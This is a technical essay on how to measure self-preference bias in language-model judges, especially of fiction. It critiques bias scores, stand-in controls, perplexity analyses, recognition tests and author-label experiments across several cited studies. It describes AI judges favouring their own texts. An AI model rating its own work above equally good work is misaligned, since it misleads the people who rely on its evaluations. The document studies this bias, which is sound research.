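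Three experts checked the matching by sorting 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. Sorting suits this purpose better than asking for a winner, which forces people to invent a preference when they have none. The experts' groups and the AI scores agreed on whether the two answers were equal in 79.8% of pairs. This is a respectable result because the researchers deliberately picked close cases, but if both methods called two-thirds of the pairs equal, they would agree on 56% by chance. The figure also doesn't show whether the mistakes favour particular writers, which matters most for a bias test.

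The matching was not very selective. About two-thirds of all possible pairs counted as equal, even though the writing models ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Many of the prompts were easy enough for any of these models to answer well, which would explain many of the equal pairs. But a scorer that fails to detect differences in quality would also produce many equal pairs.

Yang and colleagues kept GPT and Gemini models out of the twenty models they tested so that the scorers wouldn't favor models from their own families. Two Gemma models remained, though Google makes both Gemma and Gemini. If Gemini overrated Gemma's answers, the test paired them with rival answers that were actually better, and Gemma's positive self-preference scores may be too low.

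### What the baseline measures

As noted earlier, subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's taste for its own style. The definition shows what the baseline measures instead.

Take a pair of answers by two other models, X and Y. By the definition, the pair counts twice, once with X as the target and once with Y. If the judge chooses X in both orders, that is one success and one failure. If the judge changes its choice when the order changes, that is two failures. So a pair with a consistent verdict always contributes exactly one success out of two, whichever text the judge preferred. Writing $c$ for the share of these pairs with a consistent verdict:

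$$\text{baseline} = \frac{c}{2}$$

The baseline therefore measures how often the judge sticks to its choice, and contains no information about what it likes. (The published tables list 554 to 948 baseline pairs per judge. The definition would give LongCat more than 7,000, so the researchers presumably sampled them. With randomly chosen targets, the relation still holds on average.)

Now let $c'$ be the share of consistent verdicts on pairs that include the judge's own answer, and $f$ the share of those verdicts that go to its own answer. The bias score is:

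$$\text{bias score} = c'f - \frac{c}{2}$$

If the judge is equally consistent on both kinds of pair, the score becomes $c\,(f - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which is consistency multiplied by self-favour. A consistent judge with weak self-favour can therefore get the same score as an inconsistent judge with strong self-favour. For example, a judge scores 0.09 if 90% of its verdicts are consistent and 60% of those are for itself, or if 20% are consistent and 95% of those are for itself.

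In the published results, for example, Llama 3.3 70B looks noticeably less biased than Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a bias score of −0.151 compared with −0.229. Doubling their baselines gives consistency of 54% for Llama and 84% for Claude. If each model was equally consistent on pairs that included its own text, Llama chose its own text in 22% of its consistent verdicts and Claude in 23%. Nearly all of the difference between their bias scores would then come from Llama giving inconsistent verdicts more often.

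Llama 3.2 3B is the extreme case, with the score closest to zero of all twenty (−0.001) but a consistency of only about 1.4%. It chose its own answer in both orders in about seven of 1,004 pairs, whereas a judge choosing at random would have done so in about 250. The model was almost always choosing by position, so the test could not measure whether it preferred its own work. Yang and colleagues' competence check does catch this model, but they label it a "randomizer", which isn't quite accurate for a model that chooses by position.

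Different consistency on the two kinds of pair can also produce a positive bias score for a judge that doesn't favor its own answers. Suppose a judge gives consistent verdicts on 80% of its own pairs and 60% of the others, perhaps because its own answers look more distinctive. If it chooses itself in half of the consistent verdicts, its bias score is 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10, which is above the researchers' cutoff of 0.08 for calling a judge biased.

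A better summary, which doesn't need the baseline, uses the pairs that include the judge's own text. An experimenter can count how often the judge chooses its own text in both orders, how often it chooses the rival text in both orders, and how often its choice changes with the order. The first two counts should be about equal for an impartial judge, and the third shows how sensitive the test was to self-preference.

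The same mixture makes apparent reductions in bias hard to interpret. Asking judges to compare answers on each of the five criteria before choosing one reduced the bias score by an average of 31.5% across four models. The researchers report that the judges could still recognise clearly better answers, but the reduction could partly reflect less consistent verdicts on close pairs. Xu and colleagues instead let two small Llama models outvote the main judge. GPT-4o's gap over human summaries, after controls, fell from 82 to 30 points. Two models voting at random would have halved the raw gap, because they would outvote the judge a quarter of the time, whether or not it was right.

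Taste alone can produce a positive bias score. Suppose the judge described earlier, which writes and prefers terse prose, always gives consistent verdicts, and half of its matched rivals are terse and half are lush. It picks its own text over every lush rival and in half of its contests with terse ones, so its own-choice rate is 75%. The baseline is 50%, as it is for any fully consistent judge, so the bias score is +0.25. This is higher than DeepSeek-V3.2's score, even though authorship has no effect on the judge's verdicts. Claude's negative score might likewise come from a taste for something its own answers lack. Separating taste from self-preference requires stand-in texts.

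### Two tables that disagree

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* gives separate scores for "text generation" in two tables, which contradict each other. These are the scores in the paper that someone studying creative writing would be most tempted to use.

| Judge and task | Score in the full table | Score in the table of significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, text generation | 0.86 | 0.336 |
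| Qwen3-235B Thinking, explanation | 0.47 | 0.540 |
| Gemma 3 12B, text generation | 0.43 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 3 27B, text generation | −0.12 | 0.117 |

For Gemma 3 27B, the two tables differ even in direction. The overall results don't show which table is right. The Qwen model's overall score is 0.124, but both tables put it far above that on all three task types they cover. Those types make up 86% of the prompts, so the remaining prompts couldn't bring the average down that far. Anyone who wants to cite a task-level result should first check the latest version of the paper. Until then, the finding that bias is most widespread in text generation is unsafe to use.

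The "text generation" category would be a poor guide to fiction in any case, because only about seven of the 100 prompts ask for a story, poem or song. The category also includes requests for a business plan, the word "Test", and code for a Discord bot.

### Equal scores can hide unequal texts

Matching on scores has a subtler problem, which gets worse as the scores get noisier. Suppose writer A's stories deserve 8 on average and writer B's deserve 7. An experimenter finds one story by each with a score of 7.5 and calls the pair equal. But 7.5 is low for A and high for B. The scorers were likely a little too harsh on A's story and a little too generous to B's, so A's story is probably better.

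A standard formula gives the size of the error. Let $\mu$ be a writer's average quality, $s$ a text's score, and $r$ the reliability of the scores, defined as it was for human scores. The best estimate of the text's true quality is:

$$\mu + r\,(s - \mu)$$

With perfectly reliable scores this is just $s$. With useless scores it is the writer's average. For two texts with the same score, subtracting one estimate from the other leaves:

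$$\text{remaining true gap} = (1 - r)\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

For Yang and colleagues' scores, we can estimate $r$ from how well the two scorers agreed. The correlation between them was 0.658. Averaging two scorers is more reliable than using one, and the usual correction gives:

$$r = \frac{2 \times 0.658}{1 + 0.658} \approx 0.79$$

In the example, A's story is then worth about 7.61 and B's about 7.40. The remaining gap of 0.21 points is almost as large as the 0.25-point threshold that was meant to ensure the texts were equal in quality.

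The true error is probably larger. The correlation covers all 2,000 answers, including easy distinctions between strong and weak models, but the formula requires the reliability of scores among a single writer's texts, which is usually lower. Any mistakes the two scorers share would also inflate the estimate of 0.79.

A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the formula already assumes identical scores. Yang and colleagues repeated their test for two judges with thresholds from 0 to 0.75. LongCat's bias score ranged from 0.336 with exact matches to 0.266 with the loosest threshold, and Claude's stayed between −0.196 and −0.228. The results therefore don't depend much on the threshold, but this doesn't show that the pairs were equal.

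Matching error makes strong writers look biased towards themselves and weak writers look biased against themselves, as label noise did in the comparison with human readers, but it is unlikely to explain the largest results here. The competent judges chose the better answer about 84% of the time when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Given that accuracy, a gap of 0.21 points would shift a single choice by only 3 or 4 percentage points on the logistic scale used earlier for pairwise choices. LongCat's preference is far larger than that, and Claude, a strong writer, looks biased against itself, which is the opposite of the effect matching error would have. Matching error could still matter for a judge whose measured preference is near zero.

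The simplest remedy is to choose rivals whose writing is, on average, about as good as the judge's, since the error disappears when the averages are equal. Otherwise, the experimenter can use the formula to move each score towards its writer's average before matching.

### Changing the test for stories

The scoring criteria have to change first. Accuracy has no obvious meaning for an invented story. Yang and colleagues' instructions also reward clear logic and "rich details", so a spare story with an unreliable narrator would lose points for things its author did on purpose. WritingPreferenceBench used creativity, style and emotional resonance, which are much closer to what readers care about. But averaging any set of criteria can give the same score to a story with a superb voice and a weak plot and to one with the reverse, and a judge's choice between them will depend entirely on which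 quality it weights more heavily. Matching stories on each criterion separately avoids this problem but leaves fewer pairs.

Better criteria won't help if the scorers can't apply them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested fourteen language models on WritingPreferenceBench, where human evaluators had clear preferences. The models agreed with the evaluators 53.9% of the time on average; chance agreement would be 50%. The best result was 68.7%, on the English pairs. Models trained specifically to predict preferences averaged 58.2%.

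For fiction, reliability in the matching-error formula should therefore mean how well the scores track readers' judgments, not how well two AI scorers agree. If that reliability were 0.2 and the writers differed by one point, pairs matched as equal would still differ by 0.8 points on average.

Matching can also fail when the scorer gives too many stories the top score. The judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so if it were the scorer, any two AI stories on the same prompt would match exactly, regardless of their quality. An experimenter should check the spread of the scores before matching stories.

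Scorers that prefer machine text can hide a judge's self-preference when some of the rival stories are human. Suppose the scorers give every AI story half a point more than readers would. If an AI story and a human story get equal scores, readers would rate the human story half a point higher. A judge that shares the scorers' taste will choose its own story about half the time and look impartial, although by readers' standards it should usually choose the human one. Using only AI stories removes most of this error, but the scorers may still favour some models' prose over others'.

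The competence check also needs a fiction version, and it shouldn't rely on the same scorers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* offers one in which the judge must prefer an intact story to a shuffled one at least 80% of the time. In a pilot, asking which story was "better" worked, but asking which was "more creative" failed. Passing shows only that a judge can tell an intact story from a shuffled one, which is easier than choosing between two good stories.

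Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.25 because it was the smallest step on their scale, not because of what readers notice. For stories, the experimenter can test the threshold by showing human readers a sample of the matched pairs without revealing who wrote each story. If the pairs are fair, readers should choose the judge's story about half the time. With 400 pairs and one reader for each, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Label error pulls the result towards 50%, so the earlier correction applies here too. If readers are right 75% of the time, a rate of 55% means that the judge's story is really better in about 60% of pairs.

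## Separating favour for oneself from familiar style and from guessing

A judge may still seem to favour its own stories after an experimenter has allowed for their quality. It may be guessing, it may like predictable prose and happen to write it, or it may recognise its own work. These causes need different remedies. A more capable judge would guess less, for example, but might also be better at recognising its own work.

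### Replacing the judge's story with a stand-in

A judge that is guessing will choose its own story in about half the pairs in which that story lost, so its harmful rate of about 50% will look like serious bias.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, deals with this by taking the judge's own text out of the pair:

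1. Find the prompts where the judge's text lost to a rival's, according to an outside yardstick.
2. Show the judge that pair in both orders and record the average probability that it votes for its own text.
3. Find a stand-in, which is another model's text on the same prompt that also lost to the same rival text.
4. Show the judge the stand-in against the rival text and record the probability that it votes for the stand-in.
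5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average over prompts.

$$\text{excess} = \text{average of}\ \big[P(\text{own text over rival}) - P(\text{stand-in over rival})\big]$$

Here is an invented example with four prompts, all of which the judge's story lost.

| Prompt | Vote for own story | Vote for stand-in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| A lost dog | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
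| A last phone call | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| A wedding | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |

The judge gives 55% of its vote to its own losing stories and 50% to somebody else's losing stories, so only 5 percentage points depend on whose story it was.

Roytburg and colleagues used this control to recheck four earlier sets of experiments, including Chen and colleagues' tests on maths, facts and programming. After 37,448 comparisons, they concluded that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

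About half the results in the paper's main table (28 of 54) still show a statistically significant excess, although its ICML page describes true self-preference as absent in 89.6% of reported instances. The remaining 10.4% appears to be the average share of each result that survived, excluding the four results on summaries. Some judges had a negative excess, which lowers the average, so a particular judge may keep far more than a tenth of its measured bias.

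The table shows the results for AlpacaEval and for two collections of news summaries.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own losing text | Excess over stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AlpacaEval | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AlpacaEval | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 |
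| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | +6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | CNN summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | CNN summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 |
| GPT-4 | XSum summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | XSum summaries | 50.0% | −19.8 |

(The paper's text gives a different pair of figures for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, 49% and 3.2 points. The ones here come from its table.)

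The control reverses the ranking of the Qwen judges by bias. The smallest model looks the most biased before the control, but it splits its votes evenly whether the losing text is its own or a stand-in. Because both analyses use the same data, this supports the earlier suspicion that guessing explained its 41.7-point gap from a gold panel. The 32-billion-parameter model looks the least biased before the control, but more than half of its vote for its own losing answers remains afterward.

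On summaries, both GPT judges voted for the stand-ins' losing summaries about 20 points more often than for their own. This negative excess may not reflect a bias against their own work. The stand-ins for GPT-4 came from newer models, such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, and a summary that narrowly lost counts the same as one that lost badly. If the stand-ins' summaries were better than GPT-4's, an impartial judge would also produce a negative excess.

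An excess of zero doesn't prove that a judge was guessing either. The terse judge described earlier would also show no excess if the stand-ins were as terse as its own stories. To show that guessing was the cause, an experimenter also needs evidence of uncertainty, such as probabilities near 50% or choices that flip when the order of the stories changes.

### When losing is a matter of opinion

The stand-in control works best on maths, where both texts can be plainly wrong. On AlpacaEval, the gold panel of three AI judges decided which answers had lost, and pairs of those judges agreed at 0.60 to 0.68 after correcting for chance. Judges would probably agree less about stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, readers' ratings of human and AI stories differed significantly on only two of eleven qualities. When ratings are that close, a different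 set of readers could easily reverse the result.

Label error can produce a false excess here, just as it produced a false bias in the comparison with human readers. We use the same numbers as in that example: the judge's stories are really better in 70% of pairs, readers' labels are right 75% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time. We also assume that the stand-in writer's stories are better than the rival's in 40% of pairs.

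| | Judge's own stories | Stand-in's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Really better than the rival's | 70% | 40% |
| Labelled as losing | 40% | 55% |
| Really better, among those labelled as losing | 44% | 18% |
| Impartial judge's vote for the "losing" story | 46% | 31% |

The control would show an excess of 15 points, because more of the judge's "losing" stories deserved to win. The problem disappears if the stand-in's writer beats the rival as often as the judge does, so experiments with stories should match writers on overall win rate as well as texts on the verdict. Across Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, the judges' win rates correlated with those of their stand-ins at 0.85, which is good on average, but individual comparisons could still be mismatched.

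Asking judges about specific failings also helps. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges check answers against separate yes-or-no criteria and counted how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion the answer had failed. For medical advice, they compared GPT-5's own answers with those of three models of roughly similar ability, using only the criteria that both answers had failed. GPT-5 was between 30% and 46% more likely to pass its own. A vote of five AI judges decided which answers had failed, so those verdicts aren't certain, but two answers that both failed to recommend a doctor are more closely matched than two answers paired only because both lost.

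A fiction test could do the same with pairs of stories that both leave out a required character or both exceed the word limit. It would work only for faults that someone can define, and two stories that omit the same character may still differ in everything else.

### Liking for predictable text

A model writes by choosing words that it considers probable, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th token after reading everything before it, and the text has $n$ tokens, then:

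$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A text whose tokens all had a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. If each token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A judge that favours text with low perplexity will favour its own stories even if it can't identify them as its own. It will also favour other writers' stories to which it assigns equally low perplexity.

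Wataoka and colleagues tested this on the Chatbot Arena conversations they had used for their bias metric. They calculated how predictable each judge found the two answers in a pair and grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given answer. Four of the six judges (two Vicuna models, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did.

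They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. This is the most direct evidence for the familiarity explanation, because authorship seemed to have no further effect once predictability was equal.

However, the analysis leaves out GPT-4, which had by far the largest measured bias, because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for it or for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They added newer Llama models, which also preferred predictable answers more than people did. But the collection contained no human verdicts on those models' own answers, so it couldn't show whether authorship affected their judgments.

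In later work, Pombal and colleagues divided texts into four groups by how predictable they were to each of nine open models. Among the most predictable quarter, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own failing code as unrelated models' failing code. The ratio was 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for simple instructions such as "use no commas", the latter with a range of uncertainty that included 1. Predictability therefore doesn't seem to fully explain judges' leniency towards their own code. However, a quarter of all texts is a broad group, and the judge's own texts may be the most predictable within it.

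Controlling for likelihood also removed 61% of the same-family effect in Awuni and colleagues' panels, so a similar question remains about the other 39%. None of these tests used fiction.

### Flash fiction from another model family

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026), Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether judges of very short stories prefer predictable writing. They used two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released copies from successive training stages. The base model is trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning.

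Each of the seven models wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. Each then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, so no judge read its own family's work. The researchers measured surprise, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and fitted this equation to each judge's choices between stories *x* and *y*:

$$P(\text{choose } x) = a + b\,(\text{surprise}_x - \text{surprise}_y) + c\,(\text{log length}_x - \text{log length}_y)$$

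A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held fixed.

Before looking at these slopes, the researchers checked that each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story. The pass mark was 80%.

| Judge | Intact story is "better" | Intact story is "more creative" | Slope $b$ for "better" | 95% interval |
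|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% | −0.057 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% | −0.048 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% | −0.064 | −0.16 to +0.03 |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% | −0.069 | −0.18 to +0.03 |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% | +0.024 | −0.01 to +0.06 |
| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% | +0.023 | −0.02 to +0.08 |
| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% | +0.076 | −0.03 to +0.20 |

Both base models passed with either wording, so further training caused the failures on the question about creativity. Zephyr's SFT model called the scrambled words more creative 87% of the time. Anyone testing a small judge on stories should therefore check the exact wording of the question.

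The slopes for "better" are small and differ in sign. In a typical pair read by the OLMo-2 judges, the two stories differed in surprise by 0.40, so a slope of −0.057 means the judges leaned about 2.3 percentage points towards the predictable story. The Zephyr judges leaned slightly the other way, if at all. The earlier finding was that training hardly increased the taste for predictable stories, but the data can't exclude an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

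This weakens the general claim that AI judges like predictable writing, since a preference shared by all language models should have appeared in both families. But a small slope could still produce a noticeable self-preference, because a judge's own prose can be much more predictable to it than another model's. Awuni and colleagues found token probabilities of about 50% against 25%, which is a difference in surprise of about 0.69. That difference would be worth 3 to 5 points with the OLMo-2 slopes, but would count against the judge's own family with the Zephyr slopes.

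The familiarity explanation depends on how predictable the judge finds a story, but the surprise scores in the table come from the base model of the family that wrote the stories. The researchers repeated the analysis with the base model from the judge's own family and reached the same conclusion, but a trained judge may find different stories predictable than its base model does. The experiment had no human choices for comparison, so we can't tell whether readers would have shown the same preference. Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages, and some of the OLMo-2 slopes changed direction when the researchers controlled for stage.

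Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to remove that last problem by having one Zephyr model write pairs of stories meant to differ only in predictability. Asking it for an improbable story had no clear effect. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, made the stories less predictable but also made some of them less coherent. In four sample pairs, the researchers, reading blind, scored the altered stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence and the ordinary ones 5 each. One altered story contradicted itself about whether a river was on the map.

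They also chose stories from the ordinary ones that were naturally less predictable, and two of the four they read blind scored 2 or below. Across both methods, the readers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. A judge with the same preference might just be favouring stories that made sense. An experimenter who correlates perplexity with a judge's verdicts on fiction therefore needs human ratings of the same stories, because low scores for broken plots may otherwise look like a bias against originality.

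### Recognising one's own text

The idea that judges favour their own texts because they recognise them became prominent in 2024 with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model pairs of news summaries and asked each model which summary it had written and which it preferred. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

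They then trained models to recognise their own summaries and checked whether their preferences changed. The scores below are the average confidence that GPT-3.5 gave its own summaries from the CNN collection, where 0.5 is neutral.

| Training given to GPT-3.5 on CNN articles | "I wrote this one" | "I prefer this one" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognise own summary, 10 examples | 0.587 | 0.487 |
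| Recognise own summary, 500 articles | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |

The third row looks like strong evidence that recognition causes self-preference. Training on one collection of articles also raised both scores on the other.

In the last two rows, GPT-3.5 was trained to choose by length or by vowels, which has nothing to do with authorship, but both scores moved by almost the same amount. Panickssery and colleagues treat these models as controls and note that they fall on the same line as the others. The results could equally mean that GPT-3.5 learned a rule for choosing between summaries and then applied it to any question about a pair. The two questions had nearly the same wording, and each asked for "1" or "2". If a trained model answers both by the same rule, its scores will rise and fall together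 even if recognition does not affect its preference.

The Llama results are weaker still. After Llama was trained on XSum articles, it scored 0.454 for recognition and 0.485 for preference on that collection, both slightly lower than before. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of individual summaries and had not shown that a model prefers a particular text because it recognises it. When the stand-in control was later applied to the same kinds of summaries, the two GPT models showed no excess self-preference.

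Recognition may also be harder in fiction. Panickssery and colleagues mention an earlier test with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-4 identified its own less than half the time. In Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, five models chose between human and machine descriptions. The extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). For film summaries, the material closest to fiction, it was 5.4 points (−1.3 to 12.1). These figures are consistent with recognition having either a modest effect on storytelling or no effect.

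Judges sometimes favour their own texts more when they recognise them. Pombal and colleagues separated the texts that judges identified as their own from those they didn't. The ratio for wrongly passing failing code was 1.88 for the identified texts and 0.72 for the rest. For medical advice, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. But a model may identify a text as its own because the text is predictable to it, and then this comparison would separate texts by familiarity as well as by recognition.

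### Disguising the author

A more direct test changes the text so that the judge no longer recognises it. Mahbub and Feng did this with answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them fictional. Each answer included a short explanation. An outside model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms, and the judge then compared the altered answer with a rival's. The table covers four of the nine judges and only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

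| Judge | Chose the correct rival answer: before | After | Recognised own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

(The recognition figures cover all the answers, not just the wrong ones.)

Replacing two words with synonyms in the judges' own answers slightly reduced every judge's self-preference. To check whether the changes had simply made the answers worse, thirty people compared the original and altered versions of 500 answers, and their comparisons showed no detectable difference in quality. The same changes also affected judges less when the altered answer was another model's.

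But the result doesn't show that recognition was the cause. Mistral improved the most, although it seldom identified its own answers beforehand and its recognition barely changed. Swapping in synonyms also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so the familiarity explanation predicts the same improvement. Mahbub and Feng took their method from AI-text detectors that rely on this effect.

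They next had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference and recognition both rose, whereas self-preference should have fallen if style were the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that when both answers had the same style, the judge chose the one it agreed with. Agreement is thus another possible cause of self-preference. It is easy to understand when the question has a right answer, because a judge that misread the passage when answering will probably misread it again when judging.

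The stand-in control gave mixed results on the same task without any disguise. Llama-4-Scout had an excess of 6.5 points, while two smaller judges had negative excesses.

A judge can favour the choices it would make as a writer, even though stories have no right answers. A model asked for a story about forgiveness may end it with a daughter coming home, and as a judge it may prefer that ending to one where she stays away. Paraphrasing the story would not remove this preference, because the ending would stay the same.

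### Can you paraphrase a story without changing its quality?

Most synonym swaps are harmless in a short factual answer, but in a story the wording is part of what readers judge. If a story opens with a kettle clicking off and ends with a door clicking shut, replacing the second "clicking" with "closing" removes the echo. In a poem, one synonym can spoil a rhyme or add a syllable. Rewriting a whole story in a neutral style changes much more, because it removes the narrator's voice. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a finding by Chen, Wang and colleagues that rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. If two stories were rewritten this way, the judge would be comparing their plots, and its preference could be quite different from its preference between the originals.

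Small changes are still worth testing if the experimenter measures how much they harm the stories. An unrelated model can propose two or three replacements per story, and a person can reject any that alter the voice or an image. Blind readers then compare the original with the altered version. With 500 stories and one reader for each, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. That is as large as the effect of the synonyms on most judges in the table above, so a useful check needs more readers.

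Other AI judges should also read the altered stories, to show how much the changes damaged quality. Suppose the changes reduce a judge's votes for its own stories from 62% to 54%, and reduce other judges' votes for the same stories from 55% to 52%. The other judges' drop of 3 points is an estimate of the damage to quality, which leaves 5 points that depend on the judge having written the stories. To learn whether those 5 points come from recognition or familiarity, the experimenter also has to measure how much each change raised the story's perplexity for the judge and how much it reduced the judge's ability to recognise the story as its own.

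A safer design for fiction uses unedited stories. The experimenter collects stories from many other models and keeps those that match the judge's own in readers' ratings and in perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the judge. If the judge still favours its own stories, familiarity as measured by perplexity can't be the reason. This design requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which excludes many commercial models. It also requires a large pool of stories, because few texts by other models will be as predictable to the judge as its own.

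The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies and the compared texts are equally good. The row on story ingredients refers to the blind test by Chae and colleagues.

| Control | The judge is guessing | The judge likes predictable text | The judge recognises and favours its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the stories | Choice often changes | Choice stays the same | Choice stays the same |
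| Replace its losing story with a stand-in that also lost | No excess | Excess, if the stand-in is less predictable to the judge | Excess |
| Use a stand-in that is equally predictable to the judge | No excess | No excess | Excess |
| Change a few words in its own story | Little change | Favour falls as perplexity rises | Favour falls as recognition falls |
| Rewrite the rival's story in the judge's style | Little change | Favour falls | Favour falls if the judge can no longer tell which is its own |
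| Compare own stories it identifies with own stories it doesn't | No difference | A difference only if the identified stories are more predictable | More favour for the identified stories |
| Judge selections of story ingredients instead of prose | No favour | No favour from prose style | Favour only if the judge recognises its own selection |

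## Changing the author's name while the text stays the same

Every design so far has had to account for a possible difference in quality between the judge's story and another writer's. An experimenter can avoid that problem by having the judge score the same story twice in separate conversations, once labeled as the judge's own work and once credited to another writer. The story is equally good both times, so any consistent difference between the scores must come from the label.

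The earlier scoring model needs one more term for this, $\ell_j$, which is judge *j*'s reaction to the authorship label:

$$S = a_j + q_{wp} + b_{jw} + \ell_j(\text{label}) + e$$

Subtracting the average score under one label from the average score under the other leaves:

$$\ell_j(\text{own}) - \ell_j(\text{other})$$

Judge severity and text quality cancel, so the experimenter needs no human readers, panel or matched pairs. But the design also cancels $b_{jw}$, any favour the judge would show its own writing without a label. It therefore measures only the judge's reaction to stated authorship.

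### Ten models and 200 story ingredients

The story-ingredient study by Chae and colleagues, at KAIST in South Korea, had a blind experiment and a labelled one. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote the 200 ingredients for an earlier study, *Style over Story*. Each ingredient is a single sentence of 15 to 20 words about an event, a character, a setting or a way of telling the story. All of them use matching grammar, so a selection of ingredients contains no prose by the model that chose it.

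In the blind experiment, each of the ten models made 30 selections of 20 ingredients, and every model then scored all 300 selections three times on a seven-point scale. They gave separate scores for originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story would have a point) and "dimensionality" (how much the ingredients depend on one another).

The average self-effect fell from +0.181 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23) to +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06) without the judges Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. These two judges put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every quality.

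Removing these two made such a difference because they scored their own selections about the same as other models' (+0.04 for Llama and −0.08 for Mistral), while the published averages imply that the other eight judges scored the two models' selections about a point lower than everyone else's. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score will seem to overrate its own work when that work is weak, as Llama 3.1 405B seemed to in Mazur's story benchmark.

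Removing the two judges is therefore reasonable, but the resulting +0.003 is weaker evidence against self-preference than it looks. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the self-effect differ between them, the average was still 0.181, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44. The judges also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so an average near zero can include some judges that favour themselves and others that do the opposite.

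### Own work and others' work under both labels

Scoring the same text under two author labels is enough to measure a label effect. Testing whether the effect depends on who really wrote the text takes four conditions: the judge's own texts and other models' texts, each labeled once as the judge's own and once as another model's. Half of the labels are false. Scoring the same texts without labels shows whether a difference comes from one label raising scores or the other lowering them.

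In their labelled experiment, Chae and colleagues gave each judge 40 pairs of selections, each with one of the judge's own and one by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two had to be within 0.25 points on average and within one point on each quality. The judge then scored each selection separately, three times under each label.

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's | Label effect |
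|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selections | 4.92 | 4.50 | +0.42 |
| Other models' selections | 4.91 | 4.48 | +0.43 |
| Source effect | +0.01 | +0.02 | |

The label effect is the difference across a row, the source effect is the difference down a column, and the interaction is the difference between the two label effects (0.42 − 0.43 = −0.01). The interaction is negligible here, so the judges reacted to the label about equally whether it was true or false. Chae and colleagues report a label effect of +0.43, which matches the second row. The label effect in a regression may be the effect for one row or an average of both, depending on how the software codes the categories, so anyone who finds a large interaction should publish all four averages.

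The tiny source effect confirms that the matching worked, but it is not evidence that the judges were impartial. The researchers matched the pairs using each judge's own blind scores, so if a judge had overrated its own work by half a point, that work would have been paired with better work by other models, and the source effect would still have been close to zero.

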